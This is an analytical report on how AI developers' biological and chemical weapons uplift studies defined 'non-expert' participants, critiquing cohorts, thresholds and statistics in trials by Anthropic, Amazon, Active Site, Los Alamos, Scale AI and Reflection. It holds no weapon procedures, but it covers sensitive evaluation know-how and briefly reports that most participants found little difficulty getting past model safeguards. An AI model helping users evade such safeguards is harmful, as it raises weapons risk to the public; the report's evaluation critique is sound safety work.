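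Anthropic gave priority to what it calls rule-out evaluations, which can establish that a model falls short of a threshold. It applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution because it could not confidently place the model below ASL-3. The planning trial was one of several inputs to that decision. Biosecurity specialists who questioned Opus 4 reported substantially more risk in parts of the process. Opus 4 also scored 0.83 and 0.72 on two automated tests of virology tasks, where Anthropic treats results above 0.8 as pointing towards ASL-3 and results below 0.5 as ruling it out. Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635, and Anthropic released it under the weaker ASL-2 safeguards, even though the Sonnet 4 participants had used an earlier and probably less capable version of the model.

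In its September 2025 post, Anthropic said the Opus 4 decision was about "people with basic STEM backgrounds". It also wrote that the planning trials made it plausible that AI could help a "non-expert malicious actor" more than the internet could. Both descriptions are more specific than anything it disclosed about the contractors. The decision to add safeguards was still reasonable, because a developer that doesn't know whether its participants resemble the threshold actor has more reason to be careful. Leaving the safeguards off would have been much harder to justify on the same evidence.

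### The change to PhD-level biologists

In Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), the ASL-3 evaluations all test the model by itself, and the human trial appears under ASL-4. In that trial, PhD-level experts had to write a step-by-step laboratory protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Deloitte designed the task and a rubric with 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would probably ruin the procedure.

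The card also gives results for Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so Anthropic was testing PhD-level participants before Opus 4.5. Anthropic's May 2025 card lists no such trial, so Anthropic either ran the Opus 4 version later or left it out. The biologists at first took part in a different test for a different threshold. Meanwhile, the planning trial with contractors was no longer among the evaluations.

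| Model | Days allowed | Average score (maximum 1) | Average critical failures (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No details | 0.40 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 0.67, later restated as 0.61 | 5.8, later restated as 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | Shown only in a chart | 4.3 |

Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic chose two results that would each count as an important signal: an uplift of more than 2 times, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures. The uplift was 1.97 times, and one more point on a 100-point scale would have raised it above 2. The control group had four days, compared with two in the Opus 4 trial, and scored higher than the earlier control group, so Anthropic calculated each trial's uplift from that trial's own control group.

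In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic lowered the threshold from 4.5 critical failures to 1.8, citing expert advice on the obstacles people meet when they try to turn a complex protocol into laboratory work. Opus 4.6 did not come close to either threshold. Its users did worse than users of the older Opus 4.5, which suggests that differences in the participants or the time allowed can matter as much as differences between models.

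Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 critical failures would have crossed the old line, but Anthropic did not count it as notable under the new one. Anthropic had published the stricter line two months earlier, so it did not change the rule in response to the published result. Still, someone who reads only the Mythos Preview card would not learn that the model had crossed a line Anthropic once considered important. The best protocol had two critical failures, and all but two participants had at least four. Biologists with the model did significantly better than those with only the internet, but the size of the gap is less certain because the scores appear only in a chart. *Section 2*, an unofficial online summary of part of the card, gives the control average as 0.27, while another online reading of the chart gives 0.37.

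Mythos Preview's system card was the first under the third version of Anthropic's policy, which replaced the ASL thresholds for these weapons with CB-1 and CB-2. Anthropic placed the virology trial under known weapons, which CB-1 covers. The participants were still PhD-level biologists, but Anthropic now presented their results as evidence about a threshold for people with an undergraduate degree.

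Anthropic says in the card that it chose the task because it considers it representative of the highly specialised knowledge needed to work with catastrophic agents. It doesn't explain why it used PhD-level biologists in a trial for CB-1. The new policy sorts weapons by whether they are known or novel, and the task concerned a published procedure, so Anthropic most likely moved the trial to CB-1 and kept the same participants. Biologists with PhDs had been a sensible choice for ASL-4, since a state programme can hire people with doctorates.

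Anthropic also had less need by then for a trial of less trained people. It already applied strong safeguards to its leading models, so it had less to gain from establishing whether a new one had passed the lower threshold. It wrote that it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had CB-1 capabilities, and it used strong safeguards anyway. The virology trial suggested that the model fell short, but the median rating from expert red teaming reached Anthropic's mark for CB-1, and the model also passed Anthropic's marks on automated virology tasks.

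Among Anthropic's system cards up to June 2026 for models that advanced its frontier, the Mythos Preview card is the latest to report this kind of trial. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) lists automated tests and expert red teaming for known biological weapons, but no virology protocol trial. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. It described Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026 as no advance on its most capable model, and in July it placed Claude Opus 5 no higher overall than Fable 5, so it had little reason to repeat the trial for either.

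The June card also uses "non-expert" in a way that could mislead readers interested in CB-1. Anthropic ran a CB-2 trial on novel chemical agents with PhD chemists, called it a "non-expert PhD exercise", and concluded that "even non-expert users" benefited from the model. The term is defensible because these chemists were not weapons experts. But Anthropic's 2024 comparison counted people with a PhD in the relevant field as experts, and its September 2025 post used "non-expert" for the kind of person it had activated ASL-3 to guard against. The June result provides no direct evidence about someone whose training ended with an undergraduate degree.

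### What follows if PhD-level biologists fail

A trial of PhD-level biologists can still provide some evidence about CB-1. Suppose p(PhD) is the chance that a PhD-level biologist who has the model writes a protocol without critical failures, and p(graduate) is the same chance for someone with an undergraduate STEM degree. They have the same model, task and time. If extra training never makes a person less likely to succeed, then

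p(graduate) ≤ p(PhD)

The biologists' failure is evidence that less trained people would fail too, because graduates are no more likely to succeed than people with PhDs. But if people with PhDs had an 80% chance of success, graduates' chance could be anything from 0 to 80%, so success by the biologists would leave open what less trained people could do.

Anthropic comes close to this argument in the Mythos Preview card, where it describes the ability to give the kind of guidance a typical expert could give as "a necessary condition for CB-1 capability". A model with that ability could still fall short of the threshold, for example if it needs a user who can tell good advice from bad.

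None of the 12 biologists with Mythos Preview wrote a complete protocol, so for this task the argument counts against CB-1. This result isn't conclusive even for biologists, because if one in five such biologists could succeed, all 12 would still fail about 7% of the time.

A low success rate also doesn't imply a small uplift. The ratio of 1.97 for Opus 4.5 means that the biologists' control group averaged about 34 out of 100, compared with 67 for the group with the model. Graduates might average 10 without the model and 40 with it, which would be worse than the biologists in both conditions but an uplift of 4 times. A modest ratio among people with PhDs therefore doesn't limit the ratio among graduates, so Anthropic's line of 2 times for Opus 4.5 could not have supported a conclusion about less trained people. The count of critical failures is a better basis for such a conclusion, because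 it records how close the biologists came to success. Anthropic's threshold doesn't specify whether a rise from 10 to 40 is "significant" help when every protocol would still fail, so that is open to interpretation.

The Mythos Preview trial gives some reason to doubt the plausible assumption that training never hurts. Anthropic also had the model write the protocol without a biologist, using a wider set of software tools. Five runs averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists' 4.3, and their protocols ranked between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of those from biologists with the model. The wider set of tools may explain some of this, but a graduate who could set up the same tools and hand the model the whole task might well have matched at least half of the biologists.

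A trained user can make the answer worse. In Anthropic's Mythos Preview trial for CB-2, graders found cases where the model developed participants' unworkable ideas without challenging them. Someone with less training might have contributed fewer ideas and left more decisions to the model. Graduates are still unlikely to succeed where the biologists failed, because the model also failed when it worked alone. But a less trained person could still score higher than the biologists did.

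The conclusion also doesn't extend far beyond the task. Anthropic chose a challenging procedure, but CB-1 covers any known chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophe, and some of these may be easier to make. The contractors in May 2025 had to plan the whole process of acquiring a weapon, while the biologists wrote a protocol for one laboratory procedure. Without the planning trial, Anthropic lost evidence about the other stages as well as about less trained people. A model could still help a graduate a great deal with those stages even if it helped little with the hardest laboratory step.

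If PhD-level biologists had succeeded with the model, it would be hard to tell how much their training had contributed. The runs without a biologist would be more informative in that case. If the model produced a complete protocol alone, anyone able to operate the same tools could get one, whatever their degree. They might still be unable to carry it out, and Anthropic emphasises that even a perfect score would leave a large gap between protocol and execution.

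Anthropic could test the assumption about training by giving the virology task to people with different levels of education. Its 2024 comparison for the knowledge questions had suitable groups: people with STEM degrees, people with degrees in the relevant field and people with PhDs in it. If Anthropic gave half of each group the model and the other half only the internet, it could see whether results improve with training. It would also have results for people with STEM degrees, CB-1's example of a basic technical background.

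## How did Amazon turn "non-subject matter expert" into entry rules?

In Amazon's study, a non-subject matter expert (non-SME) was, roughly, someone who had completed at least one college course in the relevant field but had no degree in it. Gupta and colleagues, a team from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, published this definition in July 2026. They set a minimum and maximum level of training for each type of weapon and explained why they excluded people outside that range. None of the OpenAI or Anthropic trials described so far came with rules this detailed, so Amazon's rules are easier to check against its framework.

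### An undefined phrase

Amazon sets a single threshold for all CBRN weapons. A model crosses it by giving expert-level, interactive instruction that "would enable a non-subject matter expert to reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon. The framework doesn't define "non-subject matter expert", so on a plain reading it covers both someone who has never studied science and a recent biology graduate.

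Amazon's threshold for cyberattacks is more specific. It concerns a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of the field. Amazon may have had a less trained person in mind for CBRN weapons, since that threshold doesn't mention undergraduate-level knowledge. But Amazon's own researchers use the terms loosely. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) calls the cyber actor a "non-expert" too.

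Amazon's first published evaluation against the CBRN threshold did not need a definition of "non-subject matter expert", because no non-experts took part. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nemesys chose 120 prompts, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery systems. Three experts graded each response blind, on a scale from 0 to 10. The model refused 17% of the prompts outright, partly deflected another 18% and answered the remaining 78 directly. Those 78 answers averaged 8.7 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness, and the experts thought the model should definitely have refused 44 of the 78 prompts.

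The experts could judge whether an answer was correct, but they could not observe whether a person with little training would have thought of the question, noticed what the answer left out or known what to do next. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed a capability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological threats. That is a fair reading of the scores, because the threshold also depends on whether a non-expert can use the instruction, and nobody had tested that.

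Amazon said its CBRN methods included uplift studies, but the CBRN results for Nova Premier contain no comparison of people with and without the model. All the prompts were biological, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Amazon judged the model safe to release and promised more rigorous studies for later models.

### Floors and ceilings

Gupta and colleagues' Threshold Exceedance Criteria are rules that turn the language of safety frameworks into conditions a study can check. The rule on participants defines a non-SME as an actor with "some, albeit minimal, technical education or training" in at least one of the sciences behind CBRN weapons. The researchers then set limits for each domain.

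| Domain | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | One completed college-level course in chemistry or a related subject, such as toxicology | An unfinished major or minor in chemistry or a related field, or equivalent professional or recreational experience |
| Biological | One completed college-level course in microbiology, cell biology or a related life science, such as genetics | An unfinished major or minor in biology or a related life science, or equivalent professional or recreational experience |
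| Radiological | One completed college-level course on a topic related to radiation | An unfinished major or minor in physics or a related field, with some coursework in a subject such as nuclear physics |
| Nuclear | None | Two completed courses in nuclear science |

Amazon's minimum biology requirement is stricter than OpenAI's 2024 rule for students, which accepted any university biology course, because it excludes courses in anatomy, nutrition and ecology. But it also counts Advanced Placement classes, which Americans take in high school, so a person could meet it without having attended a university.

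The range between floor and ceiling is wide enough to include both someone who took a single class at 17 and a biology student a month from graduation who has passed nearly every course in the degree. That student becomes ineligible when she graduates, even if she has learned no more biology. Any ceiling produces cases like this, but this one matters because people just below it are far more like the excluded graduates than like people near the floor.

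The limits also interact in a way the researchers may not have intended. A chemistry graduate who has never taken a course in microbiology or radiation has too much training for the chemical groups and too little for the biological and radiological ones, so she could write only a nuclear plan. Yet she fits Anthropic's description of its CB-1 actor. A mechanical engineer or someone with a doctorate in computer science could join the biological groups with one genetics course, because the upper limit applies only to training in the field itself.

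### From 7,000 invitations to 527 plans

The organisers invited more than 7,000 people through professors and other contacts, student and faculty mailing lists, and social media. More than 2,000 registered and filled in a survey about their citizenship, age, affiliations, degree status, relevant coursework and experience with language models. The organisers vetted each registrant by hand and assigned those who qualified to a domain that suited their knowledge. This left 527 "usable red teams", about a quarter of the number who had registered.

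Each "red team" here is almost certainly one person, because Gupta and colleagues refer to "527 non-SME participants" in their conclusion and each participant wrote a plan in the first person. The group sizes in their table add up to 531. They don't explain the difference, which is less than 1% and too small to affect the findings. The paper also lists 46 technical and 32 operational expert graders but gives a total of 67. The totals would match if the same 11 people graded both the radiological and the nuclear plans, and the paper does mention that those two panels were largely the same.

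There is a larger discrepancy between the July paper's 527 participants and the "nearly 800 participants" in a Nemesys uplift study of Nova 2.0 Lite, which Krishna and colleagues at Amazon described in January 2026. The two are probably the same study, since both found uplift only in the radiological domain, but neither publication refers to the other, and the July paper doesn't name its model. If they are the same, some of the 800 may have dropped out or written plans that the organisers could not use. Counting the 67 graders as participants would not explain the difference, because it would bring the total only to 594.

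The July paper doesn't report how many participants were near the floor and how many near the ceiling. The recruitment channels suggest that more were near the ceiling, because a professor who forwards an invitation will mostly reach students of the subject. If most of the biological cohort were third-year biology majors, the result describes people with far more than "minimal" education. The organisers asked about coursework, so they could have published the distribution or compared uplift between participants who had taken one course and those who had taken eight. The published list of survey topics omits work experience and hobbies, so it is unclear how the organisers applied the ceiling on professional and recreational experience.

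Romero-Severson and colleagues expect most uplift studies to rely on college students, who tend to be motivated and already familiar with AI. Volunteers from student mailing lists are unlikely to be typical of everyone who has taken one chemistry course. The missing breakdown matters because, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting these evaluations, researchers don't yet fully understand how uplift depends on the user's characteristics.

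### Can people with no training use the model's advice?

Gupta and colleagues excluded people with no relevant education because, they argue, such people cannot turn a model's instructions into real-world action. They also argue that untrained people face obstacles at every stage, from reading chemical names to working at a bench, and so add little risk even with a highly capable model.

Both are claims about what a model can do for a particular kind of user, which uplift studies are meant to measure. The organisers could have recruited people who had taken no science courses, given half of them the model and compared the two groups' plans. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison when they gave novices either a language model or only the internet for eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks.

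Some evidence suggests the assumption will become less reliable as models improve. In Anthropic's virology trial, Claude Mythos Preview working alone did about as well as the biologists who used it, so the user's education may come to matter less, at least for writing a plan.

Amazon's study was a planning trial, so participants did not have to act on any guidance. An untrained participant could have copied the model's answers into a plan and received a good grade for steps he could not have carried out. This seems a better argument for requiring a minimum level of training than the ones in the paper, because it concerns a weakness of written plans as a measure. But it applies almost as much to a participant with one high-school class.

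The risk from untrained people also depends on how many there are. If people who have taken no relevant course outnumber those who have by five to one, and are equally likely to attempt an attack, the two groups pose the same total risk when each untrained person is a fifth as likely to succeed. The claim that untrained people add little risk requires their chance of success to be much lower than that, and the paper doesn't estimate it.

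The nuclear groups had no minimum education requirement. The researchers say this is because introductory nuclear physics teaches little about weapons design, and because the main danger is the theft and smuggling of material, which no standard course covers. This is sensible, and it means some of the people who wrote nuclear plans may have had no technical education. The paper doesn't compare any such participants with those who had taken one or two courses, which would have been a simple first test of whether training affects uplift, though only for a smuggling task.

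### Do graduates already know enough?

The ceiling also rests on two arguments. One is that people with medium or high skill already know enough to plan or carry out a CBRN attack, so including them would mix their existing expertise with the model's help and inflate the measured effect. The other is that, under most safety frameworks, the question is whether a model *newly* enables someone, and it would not newly enable experts.

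The claim about existing knowledge may be true of some weapons specialists, but it is hard to believe of everyone with a biology degree. Even the PhD-level biologists in Anthropic's trial failed to write a complete protocol with Mythos Preview's help. Past attackers have mostly failed as well. In the database Gupta and colleagues use, none of 89 biological plots caused 100 or more casualties, the minimum target in the study's attack scenarios.

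In a randomised study, existing skill raises average scores both with and without the model, so it does not by itself inflate uplift. Including skilled people changes the measured uplift only if they gain more or less from the model than others do. Suppose the model raises undergraduates' scores from 2 to 3 out of 10 and graduates' scores from 5 to 5.5. A cohort with equal numbers of each would show an uplift of 0.75 points, less than the undergraduates' 1 point. If graduates rose from 5 to 7 instead, the mixed cohort would show 1.5 points. Reporting graduates separately would keep their gains from raising or lowering the undergraduates' result.

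The argument from policy is stronger. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a convergence among AI developers on a threshold for "non-expert uplift". A study of leading virologists would indeed provide little evidence about such a threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published frameworks. Gupta and colleagues checked their criteria against only five of these, but the five include the largest developers.

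To grade the technical side of the plans, the researchers recruited people who had finished or nearly finished a doctorate in the field, had worked on CBRN weapons, or had decades of experience with nuclear reactors. A bachelor's or master's degree in biology does not make someone an expert by that standard, but the entry rules don't count that person as a non-expert either. The study therefore left out a broad group, including most biology graduates, even though "non-subject matter expert", read literally, covers them. A model that could help these graduates produce a weapon, but could not help undergraduates, would cross Amazon's threshold without the study detecting it.

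The missing breakdown also limits what the study can contribute to CB-1. Engineers, computer scientists and other graduates with one suitable course could take part, so the cohort may include some people who match Anthropic's example, but nobody outside the project knows how many.

### The assigned attacker

The entry rules covered only what participants knew. The organisers gave each participant a type of weapon, a target and a one-page profile of an attacker's life, radicalisation and motives. In the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, this was a lone attacker with a total budget of $7,500 and an "incel" ideology, meaning the resentment of men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. The researchers thought this ideology did not fit the pursuit of nuclear weapons, so participants in the nuclear groups played a black-market smuggler with apocalyptic beliefs and $75,000, who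 aimed to acquire and transport nuclear material. Amazon's framework specifies neither a lone attacker nor a budget, so the researchers chose both.

Participants had six hours on the first day, and the crossover group returned for four more on the second. Participants knew the model only by a made-up name, so that they could not identify its developer. To keep the grading blind, facilitators edited the plans beforehand to remove remarks that would have revealed the use of a model.

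### Why only the radiological plans crossed the line

The researchers call the advantage of planning with the model from the start "generative" uplift, and the crossover group's improvement on its second day "revisionist" uplift. They counted uplift as material only if at least one measure passed their tests of significance and size for both kinds.

| Domain | Crossover group | Control only | Model only | Instruction rated expert-level | Rated chance of delivery (required level) | Material uplift |
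|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 45 | 47 | 45 | 69% | 11% (55%) | No |
| Biological | 45 | 45 | 49 | 19% | 7% (26%) | No |
| Radiological | 43 | 42 | 35 | 68% | 23% (7%) | Yes |
| Nuclear | 45 | 44 | 46 | 26% | 8% (17%) | No |

Requiring both gains reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss. If a true effect had an 80% chance of passing each comparison, and the two were independent, it would pass both only 64% of the time. A model might also help people start a plan but not improve one. The chemical plans showed revisionist uplift on the operational measures, which concern things like avoiding detection, but this did not count as material. In at least one domain, Gupta and colleagues found statistically significant changes in opposite directions, so the model apparently made plans worse in one of the two comparisons.

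It is unclear from the written results how the radiological plans passed. The rule requires a revisionist gain, but the text describes significant generative uplift on technical measures and mentions no revisionist gain. The radiological result also warrants some caution because only 35 people in that domain planned with the model from the start, compared with 45 to 49 in the others. The group may be smaller simply because few people have taken a course on radiation. But if several weaker participants in it left or wrote unusable plans, the average of those who remained would overstate the model's help in the comparison that produced the clearest result.

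The rated chance of delivery has a different weakness, because the level a plan must reach depends on the history of each type of weapon. That level is the share of past plots in which attackers used the weapon or, for nuclear material, the share of known thefts in which the authorities did not recover it. It was 7% for radiological weapons (3 of 42 plots) and 55% for chemical ones (214 of 387). The radiological plans passed with a score of 23%, but would have failed under the chemical or biological requirement. Amazon's test is also more cautious than its framework here, because a plan with a 23% chance of working is an odd example of "reliably" producing and deploying a weapon.

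The radiological plans met all of the study's criteria, including the quality of the model's instruction. Gupta and colleagues summarise the outcome as below the threshold overall, with radiological slightly above, but they don't explain how they combined the four domains. Amazon's framework refers to "a CBRN weapon", which includes a radiological weapon, so on a literal reading the model crossed the threshold before the company added safeguards.

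Amazon responded roughly as its framework prescribes for a model that has crossed the threshold. It added training data aimed at the kinds of help that had produced the uplift and updated the system that moderates the model's output. The researchers report that a retest under the same criteria found the model below the required levels. They don't give scores or the number of participants, or say whether new people took part. Without these details, it is hard to know how much of the change came from the safeguards. The domain with the strongest result in a first study will often show a weaker one in a second, even if nothing has changed. A retest with only 35 people using the model could also easily miss a moderate effect.

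## Who counted as a novice in the laboratory and benchmark studies?

In the largest laboratory study of uplift, a novice could be a biology student close to graduation if she had spent no more than two weeks on certain laboratory techniques. Reflection, which develops open-weight models (models anyone can download and run), excluded anyone with a STEM education from its trial. Los Alamos National Laboratory tested its own employees and called them naïve. Researchers at Scale AI and SecureBio used "novice" for both people with arts degrees and programmers. None of these four studies required a course in biology, but the students in OpenAI's study and the participants in Amazon's biological groups who were not subject-matter experts had to have taken at least one.

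### Two weeks at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a wet-lab study that the research organisation Active Site ran from June to August 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people from the Boston area through universities, social media, recruitment platforms and community events. Applicants could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in mammalian cell culture, molecular cloning or qPCR (a method of measuring genetic material). They also had to be adults, know enough English to follow technical and safety instructions, and be free for the whole study.

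The limit covered only those techniques, so a chemist with years of laboratory work could join, as could a biologist who had only worked on a computer. It is unclear whether the two weeks applied to each technique or to all of them together. The study set no minimum or maximum level of education, so the participants' schooling depended on who applied. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the participants as having "minimal wet lab experience", which is more exact than "novice".

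| Highest education | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and models (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| High school diploma or equivalent | 11 | 11 |
| Some college, no degree | 49 | 46 |
| Associate degree | 5 | 2 |
| Bachelor's degree | 3 | 12 |
| Master's degree | 4 | 3 |
| Doctorate or professional degree | 0 | 0 |
| Not given | 4 | 3 |

Hong and colleagues describe 81% of the participants as undergraduates. That figure matches the 124 people whose highest qualification was below a bachelor's degree, 22 of whom had only finished high school. Some of those 22 were presumably about to start university, but others may never have gone.

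Only 22 participants had a bachelor's or master's degree, the level of education in CB-1's example. Fifteen of them were in the group with models and seven in the group without. Such an imbalance can easily arise by chance, and Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in education between the groups. But if a degree helped with the tasks, the imbalance would have made the models look slightly more useful than they were.

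About half of the participants studied a biological science, and a third studied another STEM subject. Hong and colleagues report that the remaining 18% were in the humanities or other fields, but their detailed table lists only nine people (about 6%) outside STEM and another nine whose field is missing. On either count, most participants were STEM students who had not yet graduated. The median score on a survey of laboratory experience was 3 or 4 out of 30, depending on the group, and participants had more experience with pipetting than with any other skill in the survey.

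The schedule also affected who could take part. Participants attended 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, five days a week, for hourly pay. This suits a student on summer holiday much better than someone with a full-time job, and the average age was about 24. The 127 people who took a reasoning test at the end averaged about 115, on a scale where the population average is 100. Those with higher scores were more likely to succeed at cell culture, so the cohort probably did better than a typical group with the same education would have.

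### What the laboratory novices achieved

All participants received four hours of general training in using language models before Active Site randomly assigned them to a group. They then worked alone in an equipped laboratory, with safety training but no technical instruction. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous exchanges.

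The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and the production of a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is compatible with models cutting the completion rate by three quarters or raising it more than two and a half times.

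Hong and colleagues chose their sample size expecting completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that models made no difference to these participants.

To get a more precise estimate, the researchers ran an analysis they had not planned in advance. They combined all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence, in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with access also got further through the tasks, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Access seems to have helped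 somewhat, but the interval is also consistent with no benefit.

A member of the study team, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asks whether a novice could use AI for wet-lab tasks "they could not otherwise perform". Most of these novices did not need AI for cell culture, since 55% of those with only the internet succeeded, compared with 69% of those with models. Results from Anthropic's 2024 pilot had suggested the same, but Anthropic did not describe the participants. The participants in this study are known to have had little experience, which makes it more plausible that people can learn some practical laboratory skills without a teacher.

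The result is harder to apply to people with more training. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that prior biology experience changed how much models helped with cell culture, but the estimate was imprecise, and the recruitment criteria had excluded most people with substantial experience. They suggest, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* does, that trained people get more from a model. In the cloning task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. A graduate with cloning experience might have caught some of these errors and so gained more uplift than these students did.

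### Who paid for the trial and how developers have used it

The Frontier Model Forum, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation paid for the study. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon also helped with the design or operations. The study is probably the laboratory study of non-experts that Anthropic said in September 2025 it was co-sponsoring.

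Developers' involvement in the trial is better documented than their use of its results. Amazon's researchers make modest use of it, listing a laboratory trial with 153 participants, evidently this one, among earlier uplift studies. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. Both the models and novices' skill in using them will change.

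The results have also informed forecasts of biological risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the study with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Extrapolating from Boston students to people who might cause an outbreak is a large step, so the forecast depends partly on how well the students represent them.

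### Employees with no laboratory experience

The Los Alamos pilot, published in December 2025, accepted only people with no bench experience, a stricter limit than in Active Site's trial. Romero-Severson and colleagues randomly divided the ten employees into two groups of five. One group had only the internet, and the other also had ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model from late 2024.

The Los Alamos study describes its volunteers as a diverse group but doesn't report their education, occupations or ages. Los Alamos is a nuclear weapons laboratory that employs many physicists and engineers, so a "naïve" participant could have had a doctorate in physics and years of experience with delicate equipment. An administrator with no scientific training could also have taken part. Each group had only five people, so one unusually capable volunteer can raise a group's success rate by 20 percentage points.

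Participants attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT completed it, compared with one of the five without. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about one time in four. Participants who failed could try again. Romero-Severson and colleagues report final totals of four successes with the model and three without, but their descriptions of individual results include only two successes without it.

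The volunteers also had help that a real novice might lack. When someone got stuck, a specialist offered assistance, such as help writing another prompt. The researchers wanted everyone to get as far as possible, which is sensible in a pilot whose main purpose was to learn how to run such studies. The success rates are therefore for novices who had expert help available.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy, because people without the model mostly managed it. They recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete, and scenarios that state the attacker's skills, motives and resources. These aims can conflict, because a designer could make the control group fail by recruiting less capable people, which would change whom the result applies to. Making the task harder avoids that problem, but almost everyone in both groups may then fail, as happened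 in Active Site's trial.

### Arts graduates and programmers

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested people on questions and computer tasks instead of laboratory work. They defined novices as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, and relied on participants' own accounts of their backgrounds. They took most of the tasks from benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems that researchers use to score models. Scale AI, a company that tests models and supplies training data, ran the study with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and university researchers.

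The study had two cohorts because it had two kinds of task. Ten people from what Zhang and colleagues call "non-STEM" backgrounds worked on the six task sets that called for multiple-choice or short written answers. The other two sets required programming, so the researchers recruited 47 people with STEM backgrounds and experience programming in Python. The entry criteria for this second cohort came from the demands of the tasks, not from any description of an attacker.

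This is reasonable for testing whether models help programmers with biology. But it excludes a potentially important kind of uplift, because a model that writes code could let someone who can't program attempt the same tasks. The study also can't show whether STEM training affects uplift, since the two cohorts worked on different tasks.

The label "non-STEM" was loose. Most of the ten participants had studied subjects such as English, film, communications or psychology, but one had an associate degree in computer science and was working towards a bachelor's in it, and another had studied computer networking. A third was taking a master's in psychology with a concentration in neuroscience. Scale AI later described the whole cohort as having humanities backgrounds, which is even less accurate.

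These biology novices may also have been better at using language models than most people with similar education. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some people in both cohorts had experience in testing models and writing prompts, and describe their participants as ranging from STEM students to expert red teamers. They also say that most of those who did the written tasks were in-person staff, and thank Scale AI's red team.

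Practice could have widened that gap. The ten people worked on the questions for two months, alternating between tasks with and without models. Each gave about 40 answers, judging by the numbers of questions and answers, so by the end they had seen a good deal of specialised biology.

### What 4.16 times means

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval, 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is almost certainly an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer rather than the share of correct answers. Accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, or roughly 3.4 times as high. Multiplying the odds at 5% accuracy (1 to 19) by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, close to the reported result.

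The non-STEM cohort's large relative gain also partly reflects how little its members could do without models. On a set of virology questions, they scored 5.1% with only the internet and 27.7% with models, which is more than five times as high. Experts scored 22.2% with only the internet, so even a perfect score would have been only 4.5 times their starting point.

Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The comparison favours the novices, because they had up to an hour and a half per question on several of these sets, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes. Models alone often scored higher than novices using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, novices with models averaged 25%, compared with 49% for models alone, so the novices got much less from the models than the models could provide.

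On one coding task, programmers with models scored 0.78 out of 1 and those without scored 0.17. On a longer virology task, the scores were 0.53 with models and 0.58 without, perhaps because the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. Only about 15 people attempted each task, so neither result is precise.

Zhang and colleagues' best-known finding about safeguards is that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty in overcoming them. They and Scale AI describe this as participants *reporting* little difficulty, but a person who didn't mention a problem may still have had one. This percentage and several others fit a total of 77 people, but the study had only 57, so the researchers probably counted some participants more than once. If many participants were professional testers, the figure is also weak evidence of how an ordinary novice would fare.

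### Non-scientists and a second model

Reflection's 2026 trial of its Beam model set the lowest limit on participants' education. An outside firm recruited people with non-STEM backgrounds and no education beyond undergraduate level. Twenty people completed the trial. Ten used an early version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Participants didn't know which model they were using.

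In this planning trial, participants had five hours to write a laboratory plan for recreating a known pandemic pathogen, using only their assigned model. A specialist graded the plans against 14 weighted indicators. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. Nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero. One participant with Kimi K3 scored 56, and without that person the group's average would have been about 1.1.

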